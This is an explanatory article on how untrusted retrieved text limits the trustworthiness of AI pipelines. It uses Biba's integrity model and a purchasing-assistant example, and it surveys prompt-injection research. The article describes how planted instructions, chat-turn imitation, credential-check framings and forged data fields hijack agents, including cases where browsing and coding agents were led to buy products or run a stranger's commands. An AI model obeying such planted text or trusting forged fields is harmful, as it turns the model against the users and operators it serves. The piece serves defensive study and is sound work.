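# Weakest-link security in AI pipelines: how untrusted context and retrieved documents limit a system's trustworthiness

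## What does it mean for an AI system to be only as trustworthy as its weakest input?

The text an AI application takes in limits how far anyone can trust it. An application built on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues) usually gives the model other text along with the user's question, such as standing instructions from the company that runs it, documents from a search index, web pages, emails, and notes from earlier sessions. If an outsider wrote any of that text, they may be able to change what the application says or does, even if the company chose the model carefully and strictly controls who can log in.

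The problem is older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers working for the US Air Force asked how a program could stay reliable while reading data written by unreliable parties. One of their answers was that a result deserves no more trust than its least trusted input. In 2022, the programmer Simon Willison gave the version that affects AI applications its name, prompt injection. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), he compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it.

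A *pipeline* is the whole chain that produces an answer or an action, made up of the instructions, user request, search, model, tools, and memory. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output.

### A purchasing assistant

Suppose an employee asks their company's AI purchasing assistant to find a quote for forty office chairs, check the quote against the company's rules and email the order. The assistant works from five texts. The operator's instructions, written by the department that runs the assistant, set out its purpose and what it must not do. The employee's request then describes the task. Internal policies give the spending limit and the approved suppliers, and a supplier's PDF gives prices, delivery terms and payment details. Last, the assistant opens a web page to check whether the price is reasonable before it emails the order.

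The policies and the PDF reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company keeps a collection of documents, called a corpus. A search program finds the few passages in the corpus that best match the employee's request and copies them into the context beside the question. This makes a general model useful on the company's own affairs without retraining. A new policy takes effect as soon as someone replaces the file and the index picks it up. But anyone who can add a file to the corpus can also put text in front of the model. In this company, that includes suppliers, who upload their quotes to a shared folder that the search index covers.

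Access to the web page and the mail makes the assistant an *agent*, a language model connected to tools it can use to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, describes how this works. The application sends the model the prompt and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either ordinary text or a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. The application decides whether to carry out the call, adds the result to the conversation history and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Each message in the history has a role, which is system, user, assistant or tool. But on every pass the application turns the whole history into a single string, so when the assistant drafts its order, the operator's rules and the supplier's PDF are parts of the same text.

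Now suppose that somebody has tampered with the PDF. It might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that instructs any AI assistant to mail the company's other quotes to an outside address. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while doing someone else's task. (Direct injection arrives in the user's own message.) The PDF might instead contain only a false statement, such as a claim that the supplier has changed banks and now takes payment into a different account. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term *judgment manipulation* for the wider class of cases in which hostile content steers an agent's reasoning, and so its decision, without an explicit command. A filter that looks for commands would miss the false bank account, but a rule based only on where the text came from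 would apply equally to both PDFs.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The tampered PDF first damages *integrity*, which is freedom from unauthorised influence. *Confidentiality* is freedom from unauthorised disclosure. People confuse the two because the same passwords and permissions often protect both, but in practice data can have one without the other. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a corporate database, which returns confidential, trusted information, with a search of the public web, which returns public, untrusted information. The supplier's PDF is confidential but untrusted, because its prices are secret from the supplier's competitors and an outsider wrote it. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, treat all four combinations as meaningful, including this one. A system therefore needs two labels on each piece of data.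 Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes on computer security that if one label does both jobs, the rules for secrecy and the rules for integrity impose conflicting constraints.

Confidentiality and integrity are also asymmetric. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* note that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without having read any. Even if a program is cut off from all bad data, we still have to place some trust in the program itself. A purchasing assistant that reads only flawless documents can still get a price wrong, and Costa and colleagues concede the same about their own system, since language models err even when every input is trusted. Integrity in this sense concerns influence, so a text can be free of improper influence and still be mistaken.

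A failure of integrity can cause a failure of confidentiality. Askarov and Myers give the example of a service that holds data under embargo and releases it once the request time is later than the embargo time. If the requester supplies the request time, they can get the data early by giving a false one. The injected line in the PDF works in much the same way. Its author cannot read the other quotes, but the assistant can, and the author needs only enough influence over the assistant to have them sent.

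### Biba's model and the low-water mark

The formal treatment of this problem begins with MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the Air Force. Military computing already had rules against disclosure, but Biba objected that a single security level could not set separate limits on who may read data and who may change it. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs have reason to read it, and logistics planning in a national emergency depends on its accuracy, so nearly everyone should be able to read it but almost no one should be able to change it.

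Biba's model distinguishes *subjects*, which are active elements such as running programs, from *objects*, which are passive ones such as files. Each has an integrity level from an ordered set. An object's level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could do, and a subject's level reflects how far the person behind it can be trusted and what the task requires. The report offers three alternative policies for the whole system. Under *strict integrity*, a program may read only objects at its own level or above and may write only to objects at its own level or below. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, judges that only this policy still has much influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model". The *ring policy* restricts writing but lets a program read anything, which leaves the program responsible for checking what it reads. The *low-water-mark policy* also lets a program read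 anything, but lowers the program's integrity level to that of any lower-level object it reads.

The payment works as follows. Write il(s) for the integrity level of a program s and il(o) for the level of an object o. Immediately after s reads o, its new level is

il′(s) = min{ il(s), il(o) }

and from then on s may write only to objects whose level is no higher than that. Nor may it call on other programs above its current level. The first half of the policy exists because of what Biba called indirect threats. His comparison was with assault: a knife is direct, poison in the food is indirect. A ban on writing to important files keeps low-level programs away with their knives, but it does nothing about a high-level program that reads a bad file in good faith and acts on it. Lowering the reader's level deals with the poison.

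The MITRE report proves that this holds along chains of any length. Suppose information passes from object o₁ through a program to o₂, from there through another program to o₃, and so on to oₙ₊₁. After each program reads its source, its integrity level is no higher than the source's, and it can write only to objects at or below its own level. The levels along the chain therefore never rise, so il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). If the purchasing assistant summarises the supplier's PDF and files the summary among the company's own notes, the summary's integrity level is still no higher than the PDF's.

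When a program reads several things before it produces anything, the policy applies once for each reading, and the result is the rule on which the rest of the subject turns:

label(output) = min of label(inputs)

Here a *label* is a mark on a piece of data that records how far its source is trusted. In an AI pipeline, as Narisetty and colleagues map it, the model is the program, the context is what it has read, and the output is an answer or a request to call a tool. An agent that has read untrusted data drops in integrity and is no longer allowed to authorise a high-integrity action. The system needs both rules, because noticing the contamination achieves nothing unless something also blocks the action.

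Recent papers more often express the rule as a *lattice join*. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and order them by where data may flow. T may flow to U, so U is higher. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at or above both. Data derived from x and y gets the label ℓₓ ⊔ ℓᵧ, and since T ⊔ U = U, anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. This is Biba's rule with the order reversed. The notation is useful when labels cannot all be ranked on a single scale. *RTBAS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents, pairs an integrity label with a confidentiality label and joins the pairs. Kolluri and colleagues also label documents with the set of people allowed to read them. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read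 what an agent produces from both. For whole conversations, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, take the join over every message sent so far.

### The assistant with numbers on it

The company might grade its five inputs like this, where a higher number means more trust.

| Input | Who can write it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The department that runs the assistant | 3 |
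| Employee's request | A logged-in member of staff | 3 |
| Internal policies | Anyone with edit rights to the policy folder | 2 |
| Supplier's PDF | The supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems | 1 |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or alter the page | 0 |

Suppose the company also decides that an email committing it to spend money requires level 2 or higher. The assistant starts at 3 with the instructions and the request. It drops to 2 when it reads the policies, and can still send the order. When it reads the PDF, its level becomes min(3, 3, 2, 1) = 1, so it can no longer send the order. The web page lowers it to 0. The level doesn't depend on what the PDF or the page contains, so it drops even if neither contains anything deceptive.

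The grades are judgements, and competent people grade differently. Narisetty and colleagues count every retrieved document as untrusted, along with files, tool results and stored memory. Under that scheme, the assistant would lose the right to order chairs once it looked up the company's own spending limit. Costa and colleagues allow a corporate database to be trusted. Which is right for a given company depends on who can edit the folder, and neither team can know that. The high grade for the employee's request may also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that if someone tricks a user into pasting in outside text, the labels are wrong at the source. If an employee copies two paragraphs from a supplier's email into the request, level 1 material enters a level 3 slot, and the formula still returns 3 for it. Biba's report makes the same reservation about strict integrity,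 which protects a system only as far as the levels are properly assigned. *RTBAS* expects each agent's developers to supply the labels and the policy, and calls doing so an open problem.

### What raises the minimum, and what does not

Suppose the company audits the model for three months, is satisfied, and gives it a level of 3. It then tightens the login system so that it can be sure which employee is asking. Neither step changes the system's overall level, because that is the minimum of the levels in the list, and neither the model nor the employee had the lowest one. The login check establishes who made the request, but it gives no information about who wrote the PDF.

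Audits and access control still matter because the model is also an input, and a tampered model or a stolen employee account would become the new minimum. These measures protect the trustworthy inputs, but they don't raise the supplier's PDF above 1.

There are only two ways to raise the figure, and one is to exclude the low-trust input from the computation. Removing the web page raises the assistant to 1, and removing the PDF as well raises it to 2, which allows it to send mail. However, a purchasing assistant that cannot read quotes is of little use. Sometimes the work can be divided so that the part that chooses the action never sees the low-trust text, and label-tracking systems for agents are built around that idea.

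The system also has to exclude untrusted input before reading it. Under the low-water-mark policy a program's level can only fall, and Biba found the resulting behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could sabotage its own work by reading something it didn't much need, and the only way to recover was to restart it. Garby and colleagues found the same problem in language-model agents half a century later. Once a tool result has tainted the conversation, the taint stays and carries over to the next attempt if the agent fails and tries again. A new conversation that contains neither the web page nor anything derived from it would restore the assistant's level. Deleting the page from the history would not, because whatever the assistant wrote after opening it may already depend on it.

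The other way to raise integrity is *endorsement*. Askarov and Myers explain that, in the literature on information flow, endorsement relaxes an integrity policy so that untrusted information may intentionally affect trusted information or decisions. (Its counterpart for secrets is declassification.) In an AI pipeline, endorsement means that someone or something with authority deliberately raises the integrity label of data for a stated purpose. *Unendorsed context* is any text in the model's context that no authorised party has vouched for. In the embargo example, the service checks that the requester's time lies in the past before relying on it. If it does, the service endorses the value and proceeds. This endorsement is sound because the policy allows the requester to choose a past time.

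In the purchasing case, a buyer might check the prices and bank details in the PDF against the signed contract, read the rest of the text, and then endorse the document for this one order, which raises its label from 1 to 2. If the assistant has not read the web page, min(3, 3, 2, 2) = 2 and it can send the email. Kolluri and colleagues build the same step into an agent, which can ask its user to endorse a piece of data before the planning model reads it. Garby and colleagues describe a narrower kind of endorsement, in which the agent assigns a category to an incoming email and the program endorses only a tag from a fixed set. A hostile sender can then change which tag the agent chooses but cannot insert text of their own.

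A search program that ranks the PDF first among a thousand documents has not endorsed it, because ranking measures relevance, and a forged quote can be highly relevant. Being in the company's folder isn't an endorsement either, unless someone with authority decided the file should be there. Even a real endorsement doesn't change a file's contents, so a buyer who approves the PDF without reading it raises its trust label but leaves the hidden line in place.

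### The same limit as a probability

Whole-number levels are crude, and there is a version of the argument that uses chances instead. Call an input *clean* if it contains nothing, whether instruction or falsehood, that would corrupt this task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the operator's instructions and the employee's request are each clean with probability 0.999, the policies with probability 0.99 and the PDF with probability 0.90, and leave the web page out. If the order is safe only when all four are clean, and if the four are independent of one another, the chance of that is the product:

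0.999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.889

The product of several probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them, which here is the PDF's 0.90. Perfecting the instructions, the request and the policies would raise the total from 0.889 to 0.90, a gain of about one percentage point. Improving the PDF alone from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise the total to 0.978, a gain of nearly nine points. In practice, the weakest-link idea means that a company can gain far more here by spending money on the PDF than on the other three inputs.

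Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but the ceiling holds without it. Whenever all four inputs are clean, the PDF is clean, so the chance that all four are clean cannot exceed the chance that the PDF is, which is 0.90. The chance that at least one input is bad cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.112, so the chance that all four are clean is at least 0.888. Because these bounds are so close, the result in this example would hardly change if one intruder corrupted several inputs at once.

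The two versions differ in how they treat the number of inputs. Twenty policy documents at level 2 have a minimum of 2, the same as one document. But if each document independently has a 0.99 probability of being clean, the probability that all twenty are clean is 0.82. A RAG system that retrieves more passages per question is therefore more likely to include one that is not clean, even if each passage is very likely to be clean, and the labels do not show this added risk.

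These figures deserve limited weight because attackers choose their targets, so attacks don't occur at a steady rate the way accidents do. A supplier's PDF becomes a better target once attackers know that a machine reads it and then sends money. An estimate of 0.90 based on last year's uploads is therefore a poor guide to the risk once someone decides to attack.

### A limit on guarantees

Under this rule, a system's trust level is how much a careful person could guarantee about the output without knowing what the doubtful input contained. It describes the worst case, not the likely one. With the numbers above, the PDF is fine nine times in ten, and an assistant at level 1 will usually order the right chairs at the right price. Kolluri and colleagues call the join of all input labels a "conservative over-approximation", meaning that it errs on the side of distrust. Biba was also explicit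 about this in a variant of his policy that blocks nothing but keeps a running minimum for each file, which he called its corruption level. This number records the least trustworthy information that *could* have gone into the file, and he noted that a detailed trace of what a program really used might give a better answer.

Garby and colleagues prove that, when a program tracks labels correctly and endorses nothing, attacker-controlled input can influence only the parts of the result labeled untrusted, apart from whether the program finishes at all. So the untrusted label on the order mail marks that mail as suspect and also gives assurance about everything the assistant produced without the PDF.

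The weakest-input rule assumes that any input can sway the output. This is the prudent assumption for a model that receives its whole context as one string, and it is why a single untrusted PDF lowers trust in the whole output. But a pipeline can be designed so that no single input can change the result. If the assistant had to find the same bank account in at least two of three separately kept records before it paid, one forged PDF could not redirect the money, and the lowest trust label among the three records would overstate the danger. Some retrieval systems tolerate a few bad documents on much the same principle.

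## Why do language models follow or believe text they were only meant to read?

The application behind the purchasing assistant uses a template to build the single string that the model reads. The operator's instructions come first, between two markers. Then there is a marker for the user's turn, followed by the employee's request. After that, there is a marker for a tool's result, followed by the search program's results, including the supplier's PDF. A program called a tokenizer splits the string into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. The markers become numbers in the same list.

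The model then repeats one calculation. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The application picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Nothing in the formula records who wrote x₅₀₀. The model can tell the operator's rules from the PDF only by their wording, their position and the markers around them. It tends to give the rules priority because its developer trained it on many examples in which text after the same marker took priority. The strength of this tendency varies, and other text can outweigh it.

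An attacker can also imitate the markers. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several ready-made attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Planted text that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded on 25% of tasks. Another attack, ChatInject, disguises the planted text as a new turn in the conversation, and it succeeded on 46%. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 8% and 30%.

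Developers also train models to follow instructions, and users often want them to follow instructions in the text they read. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a public document. An agent that refused every instruction in retrieved text could not do this. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account may be harmless from the user but an attack inside a document. A list of forbidden phrases cannot distinguish the two because the words are the same. Hines and colleagues also describe accidental injection, in which a model acts on directions that an innocent author wrote for human readers.

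The paper that researchers usually cite for indirect prompt injection is *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a reliable fix called a *prepared statement* (or parameterised query). Suppose a site looks up customers by a name that a visitor types in. The site first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it, which determines what the command does. The site then sends the name, which the database can treat only as a value to look up because it has already parsed the command.

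In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security staff not to expect language models to have an equivalent of the defence against SQL injection. That defence works because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently, which engineers can enforce. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such separation between instructions and the text it was meant to read. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

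David C suggests comparing the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit what a confused model can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. This rule is very close to Biba's low-water mark.

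### Marking the untrusted text

If the model has trouble telling where untrusted text begins and ends, an application can try to mark the text more clearly. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft called this *spotlighting* and tried three versions. *Delimiting* puts symbols before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. *Datamarking* replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the whole text is marked. *Encoding* rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode.

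The team generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword, and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the rate started between 50% and 60%. A plain warning in the instructions hardly changed it. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks but had little effect on GPT-4.

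These results come from 2023 models and one simple attack. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could type them too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also casts doubt on the explanation for why the method works. It attributes most of the benefit to the marks breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. If that is right, the marks mainly garble the attacker's instruction and do much less to help the model recognize where the text came from. An attacker can then look for wording that survives the garbling.

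A related trick, *prompt sandwiching*, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also change the model itself. The method behind *StruQ*, as He and colleagues describe it, starts by running the model on a clean task and recording what it does. The developer then plants an injection in the data and trains the model to do the same thing anyway. If aₜ is the recorded action at step t and H′ₜ is the contaminated context at that step, training minimises

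L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | H′ₜ)

This quantity is small when the model gives the recorded actions a high probability despite the planted text. *SecAlign* trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the one that serves the user over the one that the injection has hijacked. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy* trains the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in retrieved text.

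All of these methods change how likely a model is to follow planted instructions, but the size of the change varies widely. In He and colleagues' tests with ready-made attacks, Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 13% to under 1%. It also lowered the model's *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, from 40% to 30% when there was no attack. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with the instruction hierarchy built in, still carried out the planted task 47% of the time.

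### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that flags incoming text resembling an injection. PromptGuard and PIGuard work this way. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked, on the reasoning that an action that still appears probably came from the data.

He and colleagues tested several of these defences on Qwen3-4B using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks for agents. The figures below are averages over five ready-made attacks.

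| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

The detectors stop more attacks than the marking methods do, but the middle column shows their drawback. PromptGuard and PIGuard discard the whole document when they flag it, so the purchasing assistant would lose the quote along with the hidden line. An attacker could stop the company from buying chairs just by getting a document flagged. PromptGuard's average also obscures large differences between attacks. It stopped every plain "ignore your instructions" attack, but an attack that imitated the descriptions of the agent's own tools got through 31% of the time.

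### Attacks built for the defence

Those five attacks are *static*, meaning someone wrote them in advance and they don't change when they fail. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested each of twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

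Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, runs them against the defended model, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose the next batch. The team ran this loop in three ways. One follows the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Another uses reinforcement learning to update the weights of an attacking language model after every reward. The third is a genetic search in which a language model suggests the mutations. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

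Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defenses they tested more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own static attacks got past spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. A genetic search got past both more than 95% of the time, and human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One text that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as sandwiching does, doesn't help against planted text that is framed as serving that request. The defenses also included StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and Nasr and colleagues consider none of the twelve robust.

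Nasr's team tested whether someone with ample computing power could break each defence, and they say they did not study how hard it was. Their figures can't be compared across defences because the benchmarks and methods differ. A dishonest supplier who uploads a doctored quote would normally have less information than Nasr's team, since the supplier never sees how the assistant responds. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the supplier can buy a copy and test the attack on it.

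### Why a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence

If a trained model fails against attacks that weren't in its training data, the obvious response is to train it on more attacks. Developers already automate red-teaming, the search for such attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) mentions GPT-Red, a red-teaming model that learns by self-play, and a pipeline for Google's Gemini 4 that rewards new manipulation techniques. He et al. tested the assumption behind this work, that a tool that finds more successful attacks also produces a better defence.

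RL-Hammer and PISmith are published attack tools that each train a language model to write injections, rewarding it when an injection hijacks the target. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working injections. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% and produced 7,132.

The team then retrained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on each collection. One method was reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. Write U = 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and A = 1 if it carries out the attacker's, with 0 otherwise. The reward is

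r = U × (1 − A)

so the agent earns it only by doing its job and ignoring the injection. The other method was supervised fine-tuning, the copy-the-clean-actions approach described above. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with Llama-3.1-8B.

The exam used different tasks and three attacks that the models had not been retrained on: ChatInject, TAP and a genetic search. The last two rewrite their injection after each failure and get about 250 attempts per task. Running these on all 420 AgentDojo tasks could have taken over 200,000 agent runs for each defence, so the team chose 40, ten from each of the four groups. Static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B on all 40. The exam therefore tests known weak spots, and its percentages will overstate the danger on an ordinary task. The table gives the number of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks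 worked. Its last column is for a third attack tool, which He and colleagues built.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but only the first gap is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks each, and one of them favours the larger collection, so the claim that the larger collection did worse depends mostly on a single comparison. The last column is stronger evidence, because PIPETTE's tool collected more working injections than either rival on both models (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and gave the best defence in every row. A large collection evidently does no harm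 in itself, so something about the contents must matter.

He et al. think the attacks used for retraining lack variety. An attack tool that discovers one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning its reward by reusing it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both give a bonus for variety, but they measure variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool earned the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

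To check this, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, leaving out details such as account numbers. They boiled the descriptions down to a short dictionary of basic strategies and asked how well the dictionary explained the unseen ChatInject attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer collected more attacks against Qwen3-4B, its score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or slipped after the first few rounds. PIPETTE's tool reached about 0.60. It had earned an extra reward for each successful attack that its existing dictionary could not explain:

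coverage reward = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − score)

Narrow coverage may not be the only explanation, and He and colleagues do not claim that it is. The three collections also differ in size and sampling, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement.

Their retraining method addresses a second problem: a model can resist injections by abandoning the user's task. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's collection cut its completion of clean tasks from 40% to 15%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an agent that ignores the injection but abandons the task scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. PIPETTE scores each token separately. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection and can compute how likely each token would be if the model had been told to ignore that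 text, and how likely if it had been told to obey it. Tokens that fit the instruction to ignore it earn credit. He and colleagues observe that even a model without this training can often continue safely once someone points out the injection. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in knowing which words came from outside.

With both parts in place, the hardened Qwen3-4B finished 65% of clean tasks, slightly more than the original, and about 0.5% of static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The searches with about 250 attempts succeeded on zero to four of the 40 tasks against hardened versions of three models. This is still a moderate test by Nasr and colleagues' standard, because the attacking model had only four billion parameters and used general-purpose prompts that were not designed to target PIPETTE.

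### Forging a fact the agent relies on

All the defences so far try to stop a model from obeying planted instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an attack that plants a forged fact instead of an instruction. The agent uses this fact, such as the name of a comment's author, to decide what to trust as it carries on with the user's task.

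They divide the context into the instructions I, trusted data T (fields that a tool fills in itself, like the sender of an email) and untrusted data D (fields an outsider fills in, like the body). The attacker adds text A to D. Writing M for the model's output and D + A for the untrusted data with A inside it, an ordinary injection succeeds when

M(I, T, D + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, D)

which means that the model acts as though the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In *agent data injection*,

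M(I, T, D + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, D)

and the model acts as though the attacker's text were trusted data. *Prompt Flow Integrity* had already used the term data injection in 2025 for harmful data that contains no explicit instruction. Choi and colleagues' addition is the forged boundary between what a tool vouches for and what a stranger typed.

That boundary usually consists of punctuation. Tools return results to a model in formats such as JSON, which uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. An ordinary program reads these marks by strict rules, so a tool can protect it by putting a backslash before any quotation mark an outsider types. A model weighs probabilities instead, so it can treat similar marks as if they were the real ones. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 accepted forged fields in 42% of attempts when the quotation marks had the protective backslash, and in 39% when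 dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

The team showed three attacks on products in use. Browsing agents give a model a summary of the web page in which every button has a number. A planted product review can contain a fake entry for a "Read More" button with the number that belongs to "Buy Now". When the model selects that number to read more reviews, the agent buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives its buttons random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

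The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, contains what looks like a second comment from the project's maintainer, with a command to run. When a user tells the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, the agent uses the stranger's command instead. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contains a fake record showing that the agent has already fetched and read the code, and the agent approves code it never looked at. The agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanation was based on the forged facts.

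In the office example, the supplier's PDF could contain a passage formatted like a separate search result from the company's own policy folder, stating that the supplier's new bank account is approved. The application's records would still show one document at level 1, because the supplier can't change a label stored outside the text, but the model would act as if it had also read a second document at level 2.

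Choi and colleagues tested the forgery on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from the second half of 2025. The attack succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on JSON data. On web pages, its success rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. They then built an agent on GPT-5.2 and ran it on AgentDojo, where 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections, which contained instructions, succeeded, compared with 49% of 108 data injections.

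Existing detectors helped little. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 forgeries, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction. A second checker, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, passed 94 of the forgeries and referred 14 to a human, giving the correct reason for only one of them. Adding a random tag to the names of trusted fields lowered the attack's success rate from 49% to 29% with little loss of utility. The attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction, which the agent then included in its total. Stripping punctuation from untrusted fields nearly eliminated the attack on JSON, but it also removed the web links and file paths that ordinary tasks need.

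Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all confirmed the attack but none had told his team of a fix. Training may well help here too, and Choi and colleagues suggest teaching models to separate trusted from untrusted data as they now separate instructions from data. But the gap between 0.2% and 49% on the same model suggests that training against one kind of planted text gives little protection against another.

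### How low is low enough?

Training has clearly made known attacks less effective. In Hines and colleagues' tests, a crude planted instruction worked on GPT-3.5 more than half the time, while Choi and colleagues succeeded about twice in 935 attempts on GPT-5.2. The tests differ too much to measure the size of the improvement, and AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, but the improvement itself is hard to dispute. Training also helps against attackers who adapt. The genetic search broke 37 of the 40 hard tasks on GPT-OSS-20B before PIPETTE's retraining and four afterwards.

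On the other side, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model to separate instructions from data. The paper argues from experience rather than proof. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models robust, but attackers kept finding ways through, and the same has happened with language models. The paper still argues that more robust models are useful, because they leave fewer attacks for other protections to catch.

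It is quite possible that attack success rates will keep falling and never reach zero. What a low rate is worth then depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.2% per attempt, the chance is 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to about one in 10,000. An attacker can make thousands of attempts by writing a single public web page that thousands of agents read.

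A developer's headline rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers also ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered and how often the agent still finished its job. *AutoPI* notes that Google has published no coverage figures for its Gemini 4 red-teaming.

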